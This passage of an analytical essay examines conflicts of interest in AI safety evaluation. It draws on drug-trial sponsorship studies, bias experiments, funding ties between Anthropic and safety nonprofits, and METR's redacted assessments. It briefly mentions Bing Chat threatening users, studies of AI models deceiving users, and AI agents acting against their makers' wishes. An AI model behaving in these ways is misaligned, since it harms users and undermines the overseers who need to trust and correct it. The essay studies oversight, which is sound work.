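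Cochrane found no difference between the sponsored trials and the others in how they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. The sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. So the usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the gap, and an AI company's tests could also be technically excellent and still favor the company.

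Cochrane's evidence on harms, the closest match to an AI safety finding, was much weaker. Only four papers compared harms in sponsored and other studies, and the result (a ratio of 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93) is compatible with sponsorship making harms look milder, making them look worse or having no effect.

Company-funded trials may favor the company's drug for an innocent reason, that companies pay for trials of better drugs, or a less innocent one, that they choose weak drugs to compare them with. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that both happen, and accounted for them by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials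 with other funders.

In trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement. Most of this gap arose because sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well. Dosage, trial length and patients' ages explained little of it. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

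This is probably the medical result that applies best to AI, because companies decide which of their own tests to publish. Even if a tester paid entirely in cash reported every result accurately to her managers, the company could still skew the public record by publishing only some of them.

The funding effect does not appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found the effect and six didn't. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal tests of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed larger benefits when they had no industry funding. A company deciding whether to spend millions on developing a drug has good reason to want accurate animal results. Similarly, an AI company may be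 more careful with tests that guide its own engineers than with those it shows to customers and regulators.

Even in the statin research, though, sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions more often (18 of 19) than studies without industry money (21 of 28), but chance could explain the difference.

More recent trials show a gap too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

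### Medical researchers who own shares

Most of this research is about who paid for a study. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) instead covers trial authors' stock ownership, using 509 trials published in three leading medical journals between January 2013 and September 2015. In 81 of these trials, at least one author declared shares in the company that funded the work.

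Of those 81 trials, 61 (75%) favored the treatment, compared with 172 of the other 428 (40%). The researchers then adjusted for the source of funding and seven other kinds of tie, including grants, fees and employment. Shares were the only tie that still predicted a favorable result, with an odds ratio of 3.53.

Nearly all the trials with shareholders among their authors were ones that companies had funded, so it is fairer to compare them with other company-funded trials. The published counts allow a rough version of this. Among trials with only company funding, between 73% and 82% of those with a shareholding author favored the treatment, and between 43% and 53% of those without one did. (The ranges arise because seven of the 81 shareholder trials had mixed funding, and their results are not listed separately.)

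This is the closest evidence to the question about AI researchers' shares, and the difference is large. But a company might assign its own shareholding staff to its most promising drugs, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also warn that the ties overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. An earlier study of large heart trials found that authors' financial ties made no difference to the results.

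Some of the trials also measured outcomes such as survival, which an author can't easily misread through wishful thinking. If owning shares affected the results, it may have done so when the researchers designed the trial or when somebody decided whether to publish it.

Another study, by Rosa Ahn and colleagues, examined the lead researchers of 195 randomly sampled drug trials. Results were positive in 78% of the trials whose leaders had financial ties to the drug's maker (103 of 132), compared with 52% of the others (33 of 63). The difference remained after Ahn's team controlled for funding and sample size. But only 10% of the lead researchers held shares, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators financial ties come under close scrutiny*, so most of the ties were consulting fees and other payments. An editorial accompanying the study, *The ties that bind*, notes that earlier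 studies of trial authors had conflicted, partly because authors with ties also tend to work on industry-funded trials.

Shareholders in a drug company benefit when a trial shows that its drug works. The nearest equivalent in AI is a finding that a model's safeguards work, so the medical evidence supports some suspicion of shareholders who test safeguards. It is much less useful for judging a shareholder who reports that a model is dangerously good at hacking, because that finding might raise or lower the company's value. AI staff may also have far more of their wealth in one company than the trial authors did, but the medical journals recorded only whether authors owned shares, not how many.

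### Honest people on one side

Published trials can't show what happens in a researcher's mind, but experimenters can randomly assign people to a side and observe how their judgment changes. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman did this with 112 people in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. In each group of four, one person played the buyer of an invented company, another played the seller, and the other two were their agents. All four read the same information about the company.

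Each agent first advised her client on the price. She then privately estimated the company's true value, under instructions to be as impartial as she could. She earned an extra $3 if her estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

The sellers' agents put the company's value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents put it at $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is more than half the professors' figure of $14 million. Only the experimenter saw these private estimates, so the agents had no reason to exaggerate. The agents also had little idea how far off they were. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

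The experiment also varied how agents earned their money. Some received a flat $9 fee, some a commission based on the sale price, and others relied on the client to reward them afterward. The payment method made no significant difference to their private estimates. Moore and colleagues concluded that being accountable to one side mattered more than the money.

That conclusion may be too strong. The experiment split only 56 agents across two sides and three pay schemes, or about nine per group, so it could have detected only a large effect of pay. The commission also changed by only 50 cents for each $1 million in the price, so moving the price by $8 million was worth $4 to the agent. An evaluator with $10 million in shares has far more at stake.

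In a further experiment, every agent received the same $9, but some never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them first. The sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and knowing the client made no significant difference. When the experimenters offered a bet on accuracy, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only 25% were.

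Professional auditors showed a milder bias toward whoever had hired them. In two experiments with 331 participants, Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues also found that a client's interests can sway people who value businesses (*Are Business Valuators Biased?*).

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues found something similar in the 1990s with a mock lawsuit. Pairs of people read the same case file, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant, and then tried to settle. Each side tended to predict that the judge would award a sum that favored it, and the two sides disagreed less if they learned their roles only after reading the file. Moore and colleagues cite this work to explain their own results, since people who have taken in the facts from one side find it hard to reassess them. Like the participants who learned their roles first, a safety tester at an AI company knows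 which side she is on before she sees any evidence.

These experiments partly support Drake Thomas's view that his job and friends bias him more than his Anthropic shares do. But they also give reason to doubt his estimate of his own bias, because participants consistently underestimated theirs. If these findings hold in AI companies, paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would remove one source of bias, but their employer's point of view would still influence them.

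A role could also bias a researcher toward finding problems. The buyers' agents tended to estimate low because their job was to serve someone who wanted a low price. A tester whose job is to break a model's safeguards might be too ready to conclude that she has broken them. But the experiments used ordinary volunteers who advised a client once, and a researcher whose colleagues will check her work has more reason to be careful.

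### How a field can tilt when nobody is biased

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in a 2017 paper that a company can change what a field finds without changing anybody's judgment. If scientists use different methods, the company only has to fund the ones whose methods already suit it. Holman and Bruner called this process industrial selection, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to technology companies.

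One historical example is research on drugs that steady an irregular heartbeat. Companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and many of these scientists became prominent. A large trial later found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

Suppose that 90 labs test whether AI models deceive their users. Half the labs use a short test, which finds deception in 20% of models, and the other half use a long test, which finds it in 60%. Each lab publishes ten results a year, so 40% of all published results report deception.

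A company then gives money to the labs that use the short test. It doesn't ask them to change anything, and it may just like a quick test that fits its release schedule. With the money, each of these labs publishes 20 results a year instead of ten. Two-thirds of published results now come from the short test, and the share that report deception falls to 33%.

As old labs close, the founders of new ones use the method they see most often in print, so in the next generation two-thirds of the labs use the short test. The company funds all of those labs too, and the process repeats.

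| Generation | Labs using the short test | Labs using the long test | Short-test results a year | Long-test results a year | Results reporting deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 45 | 45 | 450 | 450 | 40% |
| First | 45 | 45 | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| Second | 60 | 30 | 1,200 | 300 | 28% |
| Third | 72 | 18 | 1,440 | 180 | 24% |
| Fourth | 80 | 10 | 1,600 | 100 | 22% |

By the fourth generation, the field reports deception about half as often as it did at the start, though the models haven't changed. This happens without any lab misreporting a result, and it doesn't require anyone to own shares. Anyone who repeated one of the experiments would confirm its result. Neither a ban on shareholding nor a check on each researcher's honesty would prevent the decline.

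The short test in this example may still be the better one. The long test might raise many false alarms, in which case the company's money would have improved the field by accident. But the short test prevailed because of funding, and the labs never found out which test was better. A donor who feared catastrophe could bias the field toward alarm in the same way by funding only the long test.

The process also depends on one funder giving much more than the rest. If a government gave the long-test labs the same amount, neither method would gain an advantage. Events can also settle the question, as the heart trial did. That may happen quickly for flaws that millions of users notice, but not for rare disasters.

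Companies can also choose convenient methods in their own research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Meta, which owns Facebook, used a lenient statistical standard to measure its platform's benefits for wellbeing, but a stricter one in its joint studies with academics on the 2020 American election. In one of those studies, people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The result was not significant after a correction for running many tests, but it would have met the standard Meta used for wellbeing. The stricter standard is a reasonable choice, and the academics had their own reasons for using it. But a reader who saw only the headline findings would learn about the benefits and not the possible effect on votes.

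### Technology companies and academic research

The best measurements of industry influence in fields close to AI come from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, collaborated with their staff or received their money. It found such ties in 49% of the papers, and fewer than half of the papers with ties mentioned them. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

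Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer studies of what users do wrong. But industry ties were neither unusually common nor unusually rare in research on mental health, political behavior and social networks, even though the companies have a lot to lose on the subject of mental health.

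The top tenth of the 1,210 authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out already prominent people, and the study provides no way to distinguish between them. It also didn't measure whether papers on the same topic reached different conclusions, and its data don't cover share ownership.

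The true number of ties is probably higher. When the researchers checked journal editors' résumés, they found that public records had included only 14% of the years in which companies funded those editors. The researchers have views of their own, and one of the four, Cailin O'Connor, co-wrote the open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure. The paper also lists some of the team's minor links to technology companies.

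A similar tilt in AI safety might mean many papers on how criminals misuse models and few on how companies decide to release them. The social media figures are a reason to check for this, but not evidence that it has happened.

Bosten and Kleinberg have made the broadest count of company authorship in AI research. The share of language technology papers with at least one company author stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35% at EMNLP, a leading conference, compared with 18% at smaller workshops. Only 2.7% of all the papers came entirely from companies, so most papers with company authors were joint work with academics. The field's main professional association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

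Bosten and Kleinberg did not compare what the papers found, so their numbers show only that many researchers could be biased. A company co-author may bring computing power and data that a university can't afford, which could make a paper more accurate.

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, reported that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some time worked for large technology companies or received their funding or awards. It compares this to a hypothetical health policy conference largely funded by tobacco companies. The comparison is useful as history because it shows that an industry can influence a subject by paying for ordinary academic activities, but it doesn't measure whether AI research has become less accurate. Technology companies also hire many computer science graduates and sell the tools they use, so they would have reasons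 to fund the field even if they had nothing to hide.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example closer to AI safety. In 2024, 17 academics and researchers published an article arguing that strict AI rules should rest on strong evidence. Five of them had company affiliations that the article didn't list, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of several AI businesses. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but doesn't name the affiliations.

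Company founders normally own shares, so people with equity were probably arguing for a standard of evidence that would delay rules affecting their businesses. But 12 other authors also signed the article, and Casper and colleagues don't identify company ties for them. Because the article didn't disclose the other five authors' ties, readers couldn't consider them when deciding how much weight to give those five signatures.

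Casper and colleagues also complain about what companies leave unpublished. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Outside researchers could see that the chatbot had behaved badly, but not why. Oostrom found the same gap in drug trials, but nobody has a list of the unpublished AI tests to compare with the published ones.

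Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would separate the company's influence from the researchers' existing opinions. This method could also work for shares, if researchers disclosed when they received and sold them. Oostrom's approach would also work, with shareholders and outsiders running the same tests on the same model.

Either study would need a lot of data. If owning shares raised the proportion of reassuring verdicts from 50% to 64%, as sponsorship did in the drug trials, researchers would need about 200 verdicts from shareholders and 200 from other people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so collecting 200 would take at least 50 years. There are many more individual tests, but the companies would have to release all the results, including the embarrassing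 ones, and say which testers owned shares.

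## Can outside evaluators and grant-funded groups be independent?

Researchers at non-profits usually own no shares in the companies they study, so they avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. But they still need funding, and those who test unreleased models also need the companies' permission. Several important donors have ties to Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders and staff may soon become the biggest donors.

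### Who pays for safety research outside the companies

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

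Coefficient also influences money it doesn't control. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff, mentions dozens of other AI safety donors who take Coefficient's advice.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes its share of the field's philanthropic funding as "concentrated" but gives no percentage. Its figures do allow an estimate. Donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, which Coefficient puts at about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million was 22% to 37%. The real share may be higher, since the $168 million seems to leave out AI policy grants. All such figures are rough, and *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who gives what, says its own are often best guesses.

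Some groups now depend heavily on Coefficient. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep models under control even if they resist, is due more than $70 million over two years. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

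Redwood's accounts show how uneven this kind of income can be. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article based partly on tax filings. The fall probably looks worse than it was, because non-profits often record a grant for several years' work at once. But the new grant comes to about $35 million a year, 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. If Coefficient stopped funding it after two years, Redwood would have to find another donor of that size or lay off most of its staff.

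Coefficient admits gaps in its judgment. It says it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some. It also says that some conservative groups might do useful policy work but may not suit Good Ventures. Many of its top grantees want to get less than half their money from any single source, and it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help them do this.

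### Donors with stakes in Anthropic

Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient, was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake to a non-profit so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson's statement reported by KSL. Any rise in Anthropic's value now benefits the non-profit instead, for as long as it keeps the shares. Moskovitz and Tuna did not disclose which non-profit it is, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares or whether it funds AI safety groups.

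Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, has a more direct conflict. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given away $150 million since 2019, and is the main donor to SaferAI, a non-profit that grades AI companies on their safety practices. (The article is careless with some sums. It puts Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011 at about $336 million, but KSL gives more than $8 billion since 2014.)

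SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on how to calculate the ratings. That looks bad, though SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Readers can check whether the scores follow from SaferAI's published method, but they can't easily check whether Anthropic would have ranked lower under a method that gave more weight to how fast a company advances AI.

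Holden Karnofsky has personal and financial ties to Anthropic. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025, where he led the rewrite of its scaling policy. His wife's shares were worth about $30 billion on 4 December. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he has influenced Coefficient's grants since the move, but argues that nothing would prevent him from doing so. Joe Carlsmith, who defended accepting Anthropic shares, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic ten months after Karnofsky.

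People who spend years working together tend to trust each other's opinions, and a grantmaker can know roughly what Karnofsky thinks without asking him. But his old colleagues may also be better than anyone at spotting his mistakes. The ties are public, so readers can at least take them into account.

### The money that Anthropic's shares could bring

The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is the largest commitment but also the least firm. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom.

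The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic has already transferred 846.8 million shares to it but still controls them. Anthropic has set no timetable for spending the money and says it will publish more about how the fund will work.

Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged shares worth $23 billion and that the company's match would add $53 billion, at $95 a share. Even once staff are free to give the shares away, the money may sit for years in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out a minimum each year.

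The table values these commitments at the IPO price and at the closing price on 4 December.

| Source of the money | Value at $83 a share | Value at $126 a share | Who chooses the recipients | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $170 billion | Each founder | Not legally binding |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $107 billion | Anthropic | Shares are in the fund, with no date for spending them |
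| Employees' pledges and the match | $66 billion | $101 billion | Each employee | Anthropic has set aside shares for the match |
| Total | $248 billion | $378 billion | | |

Most of this will probably go to other causes, such as global health. But if 1% of the December total reached AI safety groups, they would get $3.8 billion, nearly four times what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

The fund could also grow faster than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, which is the IPO price, TechCrunch reported. The next addition could therefore come at about $124.50 a share, and the shares closed above that on 4 December. Anthropic hasn't published how it will measure the rise, so one day's price may not count. With the extra shares, the fund would be worth about $150 billion at $124.50, more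 than double its value at $83. A charity hoping for a grant from the fund would have an even stronger reason than an ordinary shareholder to want the price to rise.

Coefficient says it is funding groups more generously now partly to prepare them to use a possible wave of new donations. It also invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to use its advice. Anthropic's new millionaires may well accept, since few of them have time to study hundreds of charities. In that case the field would gain donors without gaining much variety of opinion about what to fund.

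### How critics could lose out without anyone planning it

An essay that circulated among effective altruists in March 2026 described a funding loop. Effective altruism persuaded people that AI safety mattered, and some of them joined AI companies and became rich. They are now giving that money to groups that evaluate the companies. Even if every donor is sincere, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued existence will probably get more money than groups that want the company to stop.

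On this argument, financial dependence is a problem even when everyone behaves well. A research institute that relies on a drug company's money may never have to report that the company's drug doesn't work, but its dependence still makes it less able to do so. Nobody will find out how much less able until the drug fails.

The process resembles the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner described, except that donors would be choosing among opinions as well as methods. Suppose donors with no ties to Anthropic give $100 million a year to AI safety, including $20 million to groups that want to halt the most advanced AI development. Anthropic's staff then add $300 million a year, including $15 million to such groups. The critics' funding rises from $20 million to $35 million, but their share of the total falls from 20% to under 9% because everyone else's funding grows from $80 million to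 $365 million.

People who doubt the argument can point to the $15 million. Nobody silenced these critics, and they can hire more staff than ever. But if legislators and journalists gauge expert opinion by counting experts, the critics will seem much more marginal than they used to.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to pause AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) The refusal is weak evidence of that motive, since Coefficient says it turns down many good proposals. Charitable foundations also can't give to political campaigns, as the 2024 post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* noted, so campaigners will often get less than researchers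 whoever the donors are.

One of the essay's three predictions for the next five years is that money from Anthropic's shares will exceed 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits. That seems well within reach. At $95 a share, paying out the employees' pledges and match evenly over ten years would come to $7.6 billion a year. If all other donors gave $1.5 billion a year to AI safety, Anthropic's staff would reach 40% by giving $1 billion a year, or 13% of the $7.6 billion.

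Another prediction is that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. This is a poor test now, because Amodei wants some binding limits himself. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A fairer test would compare groups that want Anthropic to stop with equally good groups that don't, but most of the people qualified to judge which groups are equally good belong to the same small community.

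The writer also expects METR's budget to grow more slowly than those of evaluators friendlier to Anthropic, unless METR finds government or other non-industry money. But METR refuses gifts from Anthropic's staff, so slower growth could simply result from that rule.

Defenders of the donors reply that a community is entitled to fund what it believes in, and that Anthropic's staff do not all think alike. Some of them, like Evan Hubinger, have warned publicly about extinction and might well fund research that embarrasses their employer. Governments and older foundations are also spending more on AI safety. If their spending grows as fast as the Anthropic money, this funding loop will matter much less, and the essay's writer agrees.

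Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has noticed the same problem, writing that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a gift from an employee's savings is harder to classify than a payment from the company.

### Whose money the groups accept

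METR has the strictest published rule. It has never taken money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?* In an earlier appeal for funds, its founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter.

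METR tightened its rule as Anthropic's staff became richer, which must have cost it a lot. Barnes wrote that METR struggled to hire because AI companies paid so much, and that more donations would help.

Even this rule leaves some indirect ties. METR lists funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is backed by Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic but not an employee. METR also receives money from pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which Transformer expects to attract donations from Anthropic's staff. An employee who gave to a pooled fund without choosing the recipients might help pay for METR's work without the employee or METR knowing. These amounts may be tiny, and METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute.

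Epoch AI accepts money from the companies it studies. Most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google, and it worked with OpenAI on a mathematics test for AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Its Coefficient grant, worth about $23 million a year, should make it easier to turn down company contracts, but it also makes Epoch more dependent on Coefficient.

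FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, charges companies for its advice. On its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, it says that free work would subsidize private companies and that it has strict safeguards for its independence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists donors including Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a safety fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. When Transformer looked in March, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policies on gifts from AI company staff.

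METR and FAR.AI fund their reviews of AI companies in opposite ways. METR charges nothing, so charitable donors pay for reviews that also benefit a company worth more than a trillion dollars. FAR.AI charges the company, which gives it a customer it may want to keep. METR's policy seems better for a group that publishes verdicts on companies, though companies still support METR by giving it large amounts of free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

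Gift rules also can't do much about friendship. Transformer notes that many of the people who monitor Anthropic share its staff's worldview. An outside tester who feels she is on Anthropic's side could be biased no matter who pays her, like the agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments.

### Dependence on access

Independent funding doesn't guarantee evaluators access to unreleased models. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim it had audited anyone, and that how much of this work it could do depended partly on companies giving it access.

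The need for access can influence even evaluators who care only about safety. Suppose an evaluator expects to find ten serious flaws over the next five years if she keeps her access. She has just found one, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the company won't invite her back if she publishes a harsh report. Publishing would reveal one flaw but reduce the number she expects to find later by two. She might reasonably decide to soften the report, without any threat from the company or any financial gain. But if every evaluator reasoned this way, the public would never read a harsh report.

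In October 2026 Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information. Those at the highest level also get roughly the same access as an employee. METR is the only group at that level, and six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

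Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is at the lowest level and so doesn't yet have the required freedom to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

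Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, because a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't replace her with someone more agreeable, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Reuters reported, in the story CNA carried, that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open.

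### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR has criticized Anthropic in public several times without losing its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

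Three months later, METR began a much deeper assessment at Anthropic. This is the best available evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company and be invited back, but it is only one case. Anthropic also had its own reasons to continue, since it was calling for outside evaluators across the industry and would have looked foolish dropping the best-known one.

The criticism in November was more awkward for Anthropic. In its August report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The number matters because of the threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that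 one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was not false, but a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have assumed the factor was 1.5, and only someone who had read the private version could have corrected her. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

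METR published this on 5 November, 13 days before Anthropic priced its shares for the IPO. It had finished its assessment on 29 October, a few days before Anthropic began revising what its prospectus said about the threshold. METR may have influenced the revisions, but Anthropic was also doing its own analysis, and the documents don't show whether METR did.

The redactions are the main weakness of METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted information. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe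 without revealing their contents.

Secrecy had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from a few noted exceptions, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. That report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their makers' wishes. The November assessment was about how the company improves its models so quickly, which its competitors would like to know. If this pattern holds, the public will see the least evidence about the risks closest to the companies' commercial secrets.

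Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, accepted in the post quoted by ETV Bharat that they made METR's work harder for others to check. He said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his own. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations. It added that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, in a passage reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

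Readers once had to trust Anthropic's staff, who own shares in the company. They can now trust METR's staff, who take no money from Anthropic or its employees. This is an improvement, and METR's refusal of those gifts matters more because readers can't see the evidence themselves. But no other outside group has as much access as METR, so none can check its interpretation. METR's reviews have also so far agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so they haven't tested whether Anthropic would keep inviting METR back after a review that found a finished model too dangerous to sell.

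## Which safeguards reduce the conflict?

The evaluator METR has a self-imposed rule against accepting gifts from AI company staff. Most other researchers face a weaker requirement or none. The usual first safeguard is to disclose a financial stake so that readers can take it into account.

### Declaring the stake

Some authors don't even disclose their financial stakes, as Casper and colleagues showed with the article that asked for strong evidence before strict AI rules. A note was later added to the article, but legislators still can't tell from it which signatures to discount.

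*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how well people use such information. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins and were paid for accuracy. Each received a suggested figure from an adviser who had better information about the jar. Some advisers earned the same amount as their guesser, which gave them a reason to be accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high, and some of them disclosed this in a handwritten note with their advice.

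The advisers who disclosed their conflict exaggerated more than those who kept it secret, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. As a result, the advisers earned more and the guessers earned less with disclosure. Suppose a jar holds $20. If an adviser with a secret conflict suggests $24 and the guesser believes her, the guess is $4 too high. If an adviser who has disclosed her conflict suggests $28 and the guesser subtracts $3, the guess is $5 too high.

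*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two possible reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice may inflate it to compensate, and she may also feel that disclosing the conflict has fulfilled her duty to be fair. In a follow-up study, participants judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. A smaller group of advisers instead toned down their advice because they expected people to ignore an obvious exaggeration.

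Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, people chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some had an adviser who recommended the worse game and stood to gain from it. The share who took the worse game rose from 52% when the adviser kept this interest quiet to 81% when the adviser disclosed it. People who were told about the interest trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. The pressure eased when they could choose in private or had time to think.

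The dice experiment is weak evidence about published research, because someone reading a risk report at home has no adviser to offend. It seems more relevant to meetings in which a company's safety staff brief an official or their own chief executive.

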